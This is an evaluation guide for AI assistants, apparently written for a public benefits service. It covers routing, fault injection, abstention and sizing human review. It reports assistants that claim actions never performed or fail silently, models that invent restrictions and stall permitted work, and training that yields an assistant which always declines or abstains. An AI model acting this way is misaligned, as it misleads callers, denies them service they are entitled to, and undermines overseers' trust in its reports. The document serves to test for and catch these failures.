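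The flag router scored 62% because the flags were right on 62% of tasks. It would score 98% on traffic where the flags are right 98% of the time, so a team that tunes a router on ordinary traffic may never notice that it fails when the flags are wrong. The test should include calls whose flags are wrong, such as one from a person who chose "general information" from the menu but says that their payments have stopped and they have no food.

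Routers also fail when they rely on how a component describes its own skill. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated companies in which several language-model agents share the work. In one simulation, the agents had to send a contract to the only reviewer with access to the company policies needed to judge it. In 149 of 240 runs (62%), they sent it to someone else, often because they gave more weight to confidence than to the access the task required. The rate ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% with Mistral Large 3. The wrong reviewers were also less likely to find the decisive problem in the contract.

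Removing time pressure helped most among the changes the researchers made to working conditions. They also had an AI system repair the workflow. None of the 20 new runs after the repair misrouted the contract, but they retested only one model. The full chain of failures reached final approval in only 6 of the 240 original runs, so a packet should report misrouting separately from the harm that gets through. If an assistant has several specialised components, the router should choose from a list of what each one can access and which tasks it has passed tests on. The team should also include test cases in which an unsuitable component reports certainty.

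### Routing for cost and routing for consequence

Some routers save money by sending easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model. Routing for consequence instead sends requests to a safer path when a mistake would do serious harm. The two approaches can conflict because a wrong answer to an easy question can have serious consequences. For example, "When is my appeal due?" is short and common, so a router designed to save money might send it to the cheapest model, but a wrong date is a severe error.

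It is safer to choose each request's path by the consequences of a mistake, and then look for savings within that path. A crisis call goes to a person however simple it sounds, and the cost router handles only the calls left for automated answers. Among those calls, the agency may want to reserve the stronger model for questions about deadlines and payments.

To test whether cost routing undermines safety, the team runs the same high-consequence cases twice, once with cost routing on and once with every request going to the strongest model. It then counts the cases that the strongest model gets right but that go wrong with cost routing. As with any other rare failure, setting an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate requires 299 cases that the strongest model handled correctly, none of which go wrong with cost routing.

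If the cost router shifts more requests to cheap models when the system is busy or the budget runs low, the team should repeat the test at the highest load it expects. It should also test any changes meant to make the router itself more efficient. Zhou and Chan tried having models output a short code, which local software expanded into the full routing record. This often saved time and shortened the output. Routing stayed reliable with OpenAI's and Google's models but could become much less accurate with Llama.

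## Measuring what the assistant does when something goes wrong

Failure handling is what an assistant does when something goes wrong, such as when a benefits assistant correctly chooses to look up a caller's record but the record system is down. Ordinary test cases contain few such failures, so a team has to cause them by deliberately breaking parts of the assistant, then record how it responds.

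### Which faults to test

The table lists six faults and acceptable responses to each from a benefits phone assistant. In every row, the unacceptable response is a fluent answer given as if nothing had happened.

| Fault | Example | Acceptable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | The search finds no file for the caller | Say so, ask for another identifier, or hand over to staff |
| Conflicting sources | One page gives 30 days to appeal, another 60 | Say that they conflict, give the shorter deadline as a safe default, and have staff confirm it |
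| Outdated document | The search returns last year's rule | Fetch the current rule, or say how old the document is and hand over |
| Tool error or timeout | The payment system does not respond | Retry a limited number of times, then say so and hand over |
| Out-of-scope request | The caller wants tax advice | Say so and name the right office |
| Lost context | A backup model takes over without the earlier conversation | Restore the conversation, or ask the caller to repeat the details |

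A safe default is the option that does the least harm if it is wrong. For example, a caller who believes the shorter of two possible appeal deadlines may hurry needlessly but will not lose the right to appeal.

The team should write down the acceptable outcomes before the test, including the limit on retries. For example, an appointment-booking instruction in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allows at most two retries before the assistant hands the case over.

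The list should also draw on faults that occur in practice. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs. The research papers emphasised planning and reasoning, whereas the GitHub failures mostly involved tools, connections to other software, and infrastructure. Developers may be more likely to report faults that are easy to see, so these counts don't show how common each fault is. But they suggest that testing only the model's reasoning would miss many faults.

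### Fault injection

Engineers call this kind of test fault injection. It has four steps.

1. Choose cases that the assistant passes in several runs when everything works.
2. Break one component, for example by making the record lookup time out or replacing the current appeals rule with the old one.
3. Run the case again with the same question and settings.
4. Compare the result with the unbroken runs and classify what the assistant did.

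If the assistant fails a case even without the fault, the team can't tell whether the fault made any difference. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, deals with this by pairing each task with a version in which the agent should not act. Its conditioned abstention rate counts only the pairs where the agent completed the ordinary task, so an agent too weak to do the task gets no credit for abstaining.

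The team should also check the log to confirm that the assistant encountered the fault. If it never called the broken tool, the test does not show how it handles one. Answering without looking anything up is still a grounding problem.

### Silent failures, recoveries and handovers

Three rates summarise the results:

- The silent failure rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the assistant gives a wrong or unsupported answer, or claims an action that did not happen, without disclosing the problem.
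- The recovery rate is the share in which it completes the task correctly despite the fault.
- Handover quality is the share of handed-over cases in which staff receive everything they need to continue.

Suppose an agency takes 60 calls that its assistant handles well and injects three faults into each, one at a time.

| Fault | Runs | Recovered | Disclosed the problem and stopped | Failed silently |
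|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record lookup times out once | 60 | 54 (90%) | 4 | 2 (3%) |
| Record is missing | 60 | 21 (35%) | 30 | 9 (15%) |
| Search returns the old appeals rule | 60 | 6 (10%) | 12 | 42 (70%) |
| All | 180 | 81 (45%) | 46 | 53 (29%) |

The overall silent failure rate of 29% depends on the mix of faults, which the agency chose, so the packet should give the rate for each fault. Even the 3% rate for timeouts is uncertain, because it comes from two silent failures in 60 runs and the true rate could be about 10%. Any runs in which the assistant disclosed a problem but still gave a wrong answer would need their own column.

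Of the 46 runs in which the assistant disclosed the problem and stopped, suppose 40 ended in a handover. The agency checks whether each handover note contains the caller's question, the identity check, what failed, and any deadline. If 28 notes contain all four, handover quality is 70%, and the other 12 callers may have to start again.

Laskar and colleagues at the communications company Dialpad built 500 simulated customer-support scenarios from real transcripts and tested 17 models on them. Besides success, partial success and failure, their grading scheme includes "appropriately transferred" and "appropriately out of scope". Either can count as a pass, so an assistant can pass by handing over a case it can't resolve.

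The scheme also flags and fails any conversation in which the assistant claims to have completed an action, such as cancelling an order, without a successful tool call to support the claim. Announcements of a transfer are exempt, so a phone service should check its log to see whether the promised transfer took place.

Simple automatic checks missed most of the failures. One program checked whether the assistant called the required tools, recovered from calls to unavailable ones, and ended the conversation. It passed Ministral-8B in 86.8% of conversations, but five model judges, which also assessed whether the assistant resolved the request and followed policy, passed it in 10.8% on average. For GPT-5.4, the best model, the figures were 90.6% and 45.0%. Laskar and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred, so readers can't tell from their results which models hand over well.

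### Faults that retrying does not repair

In the OrchestraBench project, Chen and colleagues measured recovery from five kinds of fault. They injected each fault 30 times into a chain of calculations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through step by step. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four departments.

| Fault | Recovery, plain arithmetic | Recovery, loan application |
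|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| False information enters the context | 0% | 0% |
| Two components give conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| A step runs too early | 0% | 0% |

Claude could see that a tool had failed and could do the sum by hand, but it carried on with false values because they looked like any others. Retrying only delayed detection of the last three faults, because the cause was still there on the second attempt.

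Giving the model a trusted value to compare against did help. When Chen and colleagues let the model correct errors and gave it the right result from the previous step, it recovered from 67% of the less obvious faults, compared with 8% without that result. For a benefits assistant, this suggests checking a deadline against an authoritative table instead of asking the model to recheck its answer.

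An undetected error at the start of a three-step chain also corrupted 0.9 later steps on average, and one at the start of a seven-step chain corrupted 4.7. The test's design partly explains this, since each step uses the previous result.

The 100% recovery from tool failures probably won't carry over to other tasks. A model can redo a sum, but it can't work out a caller's payment date without the record, and giving a date anyway would be a silent failure. The experiment also used one agent and artificial tasks, although Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern on the arithmetic.

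### When one model replaces another

Some assistants switch to another company's model when their usual one is unavailable. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested whether the new model still has the conversation. In each of its 150 test conversations, the user states a fact, such as a passcode, discusses other things, and finally asks for the fact. Pandey and Singh made the first model fail at that last question, and ran the whole set five times.

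When the software forwarded the full conversation, the second model gave the right fact in 744 of 750 trials (99.2%). When the software forwarded only the last message, the second model never gave it, and could not have, because that message did not contain the fact.

The zero also doesn't show that existing products lose conversations. Pandey and Singh themselves say that the routing product LiteLLM forwards an identical request to the backup model, and such requests normally contain the whole conversation. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which has its own routing system. The test is still useful because both versions of the software always returned a response, so a monitor that checks only for a response would have reported no problem with either.

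An early prototype preserved nearly all the facts when it handled five conversations at a time, but only about 28% when it handled 100, because the test software mixed up messages from different conversations. On a benefits phone line, a similar fault could give one caller another caller's details.

In another trial, all the waiting requests retried a backup service at the same fixed interval and kept overloading it. Lengthening the wait after each retry and varying it at random solved the problem. Neither problem would show up in a test that makes one call at a time, so the team should also inject faults at the highest load it expects.

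### Two ways to get abstention wrong

Abstention means withholding an answer because the evidence or the assistant's competence does not allow one. It has two error rates: the share of unanswerable questions that the assistant answers and the share of answerable questions that it declines. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test that pairs questions with evidence such as images, also treats a question as unanswerable if several answers are equally defensible.

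Either rate alone is easy to game, because an assistant can avoid answering unanswerable questions by always saying "I don't know", or avoid declining answerable ones by always answering. Training can accidentally produce an assistant that always declines. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to reach the goal in a maze, or go to a safe square if it could not. With a reward of 1 for the goal and 0.4 for the safe square, two standard training methods soon produced a program that always went to the safe square.

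A simple way to test whether an assistant abstains selectively is to subtract its abstention rate on answerable questions from its rate on unanswerable ones. The difference is zero for an assistant that always abstains, never abstains, or abstains at random.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for eight recent models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The table shows four of the models.

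| Model | Declined with the right answer present | Answered with the right answer absent | Difference in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 points |

Astra did far better than the other models on questions without a right answer, but it also declined most of the questions that had one. Removing the right answer changed its behaviour only modestly. For six of the eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

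An assistant that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question is right to decline it, and these questions were hard. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates avoiding wrong answers from avoiding unanswerable questions, and finds that the two need different warning signals. A model's uncertainty about its answer helps it avoid wrong answers but is not enough to identify unanswerable questions. The packet should therefore divide the declined answerable questions into those the assistant gets right when told to answer and those it gets wrong, since only the first group is a clear loss. Some questions in the Arctic test may also be faulty, because language models wrote and checked them and no expert reviewed them.

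How often an assistant should abstain depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention c and an error 0, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c. At c = 0.8, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Arora and colleagues used scores like these in an improved training method. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their most cautious model cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. That may suit a maths assistant, but a phone assistant that abstained as often would transfer most callers to staff.

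### What AbstentionBench found, and what came later

Much of the recent work responds to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, a false premise or missing details. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight.

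Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mainly measuring the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The researchers also checked for excessive abstention and found little of it, but Wilcox and colleagues' results show that some models now abstain too often.

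The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and later work suggests that the failure to abstain is at least partly fixable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, although they failed to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a way to reduce this failure through training.

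Instructions can also greatly change how often a model abstains. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of models that control robots, a defensive prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's average abstention rate from about 12% to 82%. A team that adds such a prompt also needs to rerun its answerable cases, because the assistant may now refuse ordinary requests too.

### Problems noticed but not acted on

An assistant can also recognise a problem and do nothing about it. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six AI systems manage simulated household and work matters for 60 days. The eight simulations contained 192 problems, such as an insurer still listing a paid premium as owing. Each system went through the simulations three times. The table shows the share of problems that reached each stage in three of the systems.

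| System | Identified in time, with evidence | Took a suitable action | Achieved the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Astra and DeepSeek identified problems about equally often, but Astra acted on more of them. Part of the difference may come from the software around the models, since Astra ran in a different set-up. Grok identified 289 problems in time but took no suitable action on 128 of them (44%). A test that measured only whether the assistant noticed the problem would have counted all 289 as passes.

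Some systems failed to return to a task after a temporary obstacle had gone. On day 10, Gemini tried to ask about two overlapping appointments, but the contact was unavailable. The contact was available by day 15 and the deadline was day 22, but Gemini never asked again.

Others invented restrictions. After a request about a rent review was rejected, Qwen saved a note to retry once another record arrived, although none was required. Five days later it was still waiting. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding contact with someone. It made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the false note and in all 60 with a corrected one.

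When an error message named the field to correct or the next step, and there was still time, the five systems that shared a set-up always followed up with a successful new request. For a benefits assistant that can leave a task open, the test should therefore include a tool that fails one day and works the next, and a rejection with a vague reason. The packet should report separate rates for noticing the problem, acting on it and resolving it.

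### Consistency over repeated runs

An assistant that handles a fault well once may not do so again, and an average success rate of 90% does not show whether the same cases fail every time. Suppose each case is run eight times. If the same 10% of cases always fail, the other 90% will pass all eight runs. If every run instead has an independent 90% chance of passing, only 43% of cases will pass all eight (0.9⁸), and raising that share to 90% would require a success rate of 98.7% per run.

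Real systems have both stable and unstable failures. In OptionWorld, 65% of failures were on problems that the same system failed to resolve in all three runs. But Zhang and colleagues also examined 301 system-problem pairs in which the system had the facts and identified the problem in time in every run. The system succeeded in all three runs for 143 pairs, in one or two runs for 119, and in none for 39.

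An assistant's totals can stay similar across repeated runs even when its decisions on individual records change. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking screen the titles and abstracts of 1,131 records twice, with the same instructions and files, to decide which deserved a full reading. The first run kept 493 records, including 261 of the 316 studies later found eligible. The second kept 509, including 262 of the eligible studies.

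The two runs nevertheless disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). Among the eligible studies, 14 passed only in the first run and 15 only in the second. If an assistant screened benefit claims this way, two runs with the same error rate could turn away different people. People are also inconsistent, as an expert and a team of four human assistants agreed on only 73% of the same records, though that compares different people rather than one person judging twice.

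The true number of missed studies may be higher, because the researchers checked eligibility only for records that at least one of four screening procedures had kept. They also used ChatGPT's ordinary web interface, so an unannounced change to the service could explain some of the disagreement.

Disagreement between runs can serve as a warning. If the researchers had kept every record that either run kept, they would have found 276 eligible studies, 15 more than with the first run alone, but they would have had to read 55 more records. A benefits team could likewise run the assistant twice on severe cases and send any with differing results to staff. That would not catch errors that occur in both runs, such as the 40 eligible studies that ChatGPT missed both times.

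## Measuring human review and setting how much of it is needed

Sending doubtful cases to staff makes an assistant safer only if the staff correct the errors in them. If a team relies on a person checking every answer, it can test how well reviewers do this, much as it tests the assistant's accuracy. It can then use the results to work out how many cases reviewers need to see.

### Four measures of review

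Suppose an agency's benefits assistant drafts replies, and staff approve or correct each draft before sending it. To test the staff, the agency mixes 40 drafts that contain planted errors with 160 correct ones.

| Measure | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors that reviewers corrected, divided by all planted errors | 28/40 = 70% |
| Wrong override rate | Correct drafts that reviewers made wrong, divided by all correct drafts | 8/160 = 5% |
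| Time per case | Average time from opening a draft to sending it | 3 minutes |
| Capacity | Drafts a reviewer can handle in a day before the catch rate falls | 100 |

With only 40 planted errors, the lower confidence bound on the catch rate is about 56%.

Review success, h, is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. If p is the share of drafts that are right before review, k is the catch rate and w is the wrong override rate, then h = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)k. When 60% of the drafts are right, these reviewers achieve 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85.

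Review can also lower accuracy. If 98% of the drafts are right, the same reviewers introduce more errors than they remove, and only 94.5% of the replies are right afterwards. Review breaks even when the share of drafts that are right is k/(k + w), which is 93% here. Above that, review is worthwhile only if the errors that reviewers remove are more serious than the ones they introduce.

Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an example in which checking a whole draft takes nine lookups of three minutes each, and a missed error leads to ten hours of work. By the paper's calculation, checking every draft in full saves time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contain an error. That assumes the check finds every error; if it finds 70%, the threshold rises to 6.4%. The calculation suits errors that someone can repair with extra work, but not harms such as a lost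 right to appeal, which staff hours measure poorly.

Reviewing AI-drafted replies may not be quicker than writing them from scratch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real use, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

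### Planting errors

The planted errors should resemble the assistant's own, such as a wrong deadline or a missing exception. Some should be severe, and some should be omissions, which are easy to miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a team that copies the test should also measure the wrong override rate.

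If one draft in five is wrong, as in the example above, reviewers may become more suspicious than in normal work. Planting errors in the ordinary queue at roughly their natural rate is better, though this takes longer. The agency can tell staff that it runs such tests without saying when. The software must hold back the planted drafts so that no caller receives one.

Graders who don't know which drafts contained planted errors then judge the final replies. They should count only the errors that reviewers corrected, not those they merely suspected. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). They caught 55% of four-point errors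 but only 29% of two-point errors.

The number of edits is not a substitute for the catch rate. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians sent 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes without changing a word, but some of those notes may have been perfect. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between physicians, which suggests very different habits but doesn't show whose notes were more accurate.

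### How often reviewers miss errors

The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely between tasks. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted these details, but the least experienced physician did not.

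The difference is likely due in part to what the reviewer already knows. Someone who dictated a note or has the patient's record at hand can see that a sentence is wrong, while someone checking an appeal deadline may have to look it up.

Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience therefore gave only partial protection. The experiment does not show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a real clinic, because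 nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong by design.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT about invented patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those given flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

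Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that links its answers to medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer.

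| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive citations at random, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have rated its sources more generously. Still, a team should plant some errors with plausible citations, such as an outdated deadline with a citation to the old rule.

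Over-reliance doesn't appear in every study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the result would be the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

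### The NOHARM physician study

Reviewers can also discard good advice. In their NOHARM paper, Wu and colleagues report a randomised experiment that studied this with 101 US generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They could use only conventional, non-AI resources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 in a chat window for two, and could use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI tools, for the other two. The researchers varied the order and scored all 606 plans against the benchmark's lists of appropriate and harmful actions.

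The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap between plans written with AI and plans written without it was larger, but the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had different cases.

Even with help, the physicians scored below many AI systems working alone. When they used the chat window, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians' own contributions were valuable too.

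The benchmark's strict scoring may exaggerate the loss, since many of the omitted items were counselling and follow-up, which a physician might do without writing down. But the physicians had nearly the same instructions as the models.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials of physicians working with language models, none of which showed a clear advantage for the physician and AI together over the AI alone. In the first, from 2024, GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, from 2025, physicians using GPT-4 had better patient-care scores, but they took more time. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the physician's own opinion. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

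A reviewed answer therefore isn't necessarily better than an unreviewed one. A team should test its reviewers in the workflow they will use, because correcting a finished draft is a different task from writing a plan with an adviser.

### Choosing which cases to review

Few organisations have the staff to review everything. In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a method for finding the least human review needed to meet a reliability target.

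The method needs a routing signal, a number available when the assistant finishes a case that tends to be higher when the work is right. The case study uses the confidence that each system states in its report. The team sets a threshold, accepts cases at or above it without review, and sends the rest to staff. Four quantities describe the result:

- c, the coverage, is the share of cases accepted without review, so the review burden is 1 − c.
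- a is the share of accepted cases that are right.
- h is the review success.
- R, the system reliability, is the share of all cases that are right in the end.

The combined reliability of the assistant and its reviewers is R = c·a + (1 − c)·h, where c is the share of cases the assistant handles alone, a is the share of those it gets right, and h is the share of the remaining cases that reviewers get right. If c = 0.7, a = 0.9 and h = 0.8, then R = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

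The team uses its tuning cases to compute R at every possible threshold, then picks the cheapest threshold that reaches the target. If each review costs the same, this is the one with the highest coverage. The team then applies that threshold, unchanged, to the held-out cases. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on R for those cases reaches the target.

One run of each case is enough to try every threshold, because review begins after the assistant has finished. If staff can step in earlier, for example to approve a tool call, their decisions change what the assistant does next, so the team has to run or simulate each review rule separately. READY allows for earlier review, but the case study tests only review at the end.

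### Ranking quality and accuracy

The risk-coverage curve shows how well an assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To draw it, the team sorts the cases by confidence, accepts only the most confident ones, and plots the error rate among them (the risk) against the share of cases accepted (the coverage).

On the tuning cases, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong than GPT-5.4's was. The two systems had almost the same error rates when the team accepted every case, 27.5% for Sonnet 5 and 27.2% for GPT-5.4. When the team accepted only the half of the cases about which each system was most confident, Sonnet 5's error rate fell to 16.3% and GPT-5.4's to 20.8%.

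AUROC measures how well a system's confidence ranks its answers, separately from its accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across the 16 systems in the case study, AUROC was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation −0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies, 66.4%, but the highest AUROC, 0.711.

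The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, combines the two, and lower is better. It was strongly correlated with accuracy (−0.80), so a team that reports only AURC may miss that a system ranks its work badly. For setting a threshold, the order of the confidence values matters more than the values themselves. An assistant that states 99% confidence for its right answers and 95% for its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would separate them.

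### Results on 750 clinical audits

The case study uses the hospital audits that the kidney-injury example comes from. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 audits, with 375 for tuning and 375 held out. The target reliability was 76%, and they assumed a review success of 0.9.

The thresholds were chosen to reach 81% on the tuning cases, because a threshold that barely meets the target there often misses it on new cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

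The table shows four systems. Accuracy and AUROC come from the tuning cases and the other columns from the held-out cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Reliability R | Lower bound on R | Break-even review success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 0.762 | 0.725 | None |
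| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.760 |

For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 392 reviews and Sonnet 5 would need 296. The formula also gives the success rate among the accepted audits, a = (R − (1 − c)h)/c. This rate is (0.856 − 0.296 × 0.9)/0.704, or about 0.84, for Sonnet 5 and (0.828 − 0.392 × 0.9)/0.608, or about 0.78, for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 therefore had a higher success rate among accepted audits, even though more of its audits were accepted.

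Ranking quality does not fully explain that difference, because the two systems were equally accurate only on the tuning cases. On the held-out cases, the published results for each type of verdict imply an overall accuracy of about 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4.

The review burden at a single target can also mislead, because a system's stated confidence takes only certain values and the nearest usable threshold may overshoot the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the tuning cases, and Qwen ranked its work better. But Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 0.874, far more than the target required. Comparing systems at several targets is safer. For example, Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 at a target of 80% (41.6% against 59.2%), while at 71% their burdens were nearly equal and GPT-5.4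 did not qualify.

GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems and sent the fewest audits to review, but it failed because the lower bound on its reliability was 0.725, below the target. The estimate itself was 0.762, only just above the target. At this threshold, reviewers would see only 10.9% of the audits, so even perfect review would raise the lower bound to just 0.74, which would still fail.

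Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only with human review of every audit. Its stated confidence took only five values, and no threshold short of full review met the target with the required margin. Its reliability of 0.9 is the reviewers' assumed success rate. A packet should report such a result as a failure to automate anything, even if the system formally passes.

### When the reviewers are worse than assumed

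Nobody reviewed the audits in the case study, so h = 0.9 is an assumption. Reliability R is a weighted average of a and h, and a was below 0.9 at every coverage observed. No threshold could therefore raise R above 0.9, however many audits it sent to review. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its audits to review. An organisation that needs 95% reliability would have to improve the reviewers or the assistant.

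Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values of h. The table gives the review burden at the 76% target.

| Assumed review success | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Systems that must send everything to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41.6% | 68.8% | 9 of 16 |
| 0.85 | 29.6% | 49.9% | 2 of 16 |
| 0.90 | 29.6% | 39.2% | 1 of 16 |
| 0.95 | 25.6% | 29.3% | 1 of 16 |
| 1.00 | 25.6% | 27.2% | None |

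The difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is 27 points if reviewers succeed 80% of the time, but less than two points if they always succeed. A team choosing between them would need to know how often its own reviewers succeed.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-aid payments, also assumes a success rate for human review, with reviewers correcting 80% of the real errors that an AI tool flags. When jurisdictions review only flagged cases, 17 reach the simulation's target if reviewers correct 60% of these errors, and 21 do if they correct all of them. When jurisdictions add ordinary review, these counts rise to 24 and 27. The combined approach depends less on the AI because ordinary review can also find errors in unflagged cases.

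READY's break-even review success is the lowest h at which the chosen threshold still qualifies, 0.677 for Sonnet 5 and 0.805 for GPT-5.4. An organisation can check the assumption more easily by comparing these values with the results of its own planted-error test. If it measures h on a sample, it should use the lower confidence bound, as Chatrath and colleagues recommend.

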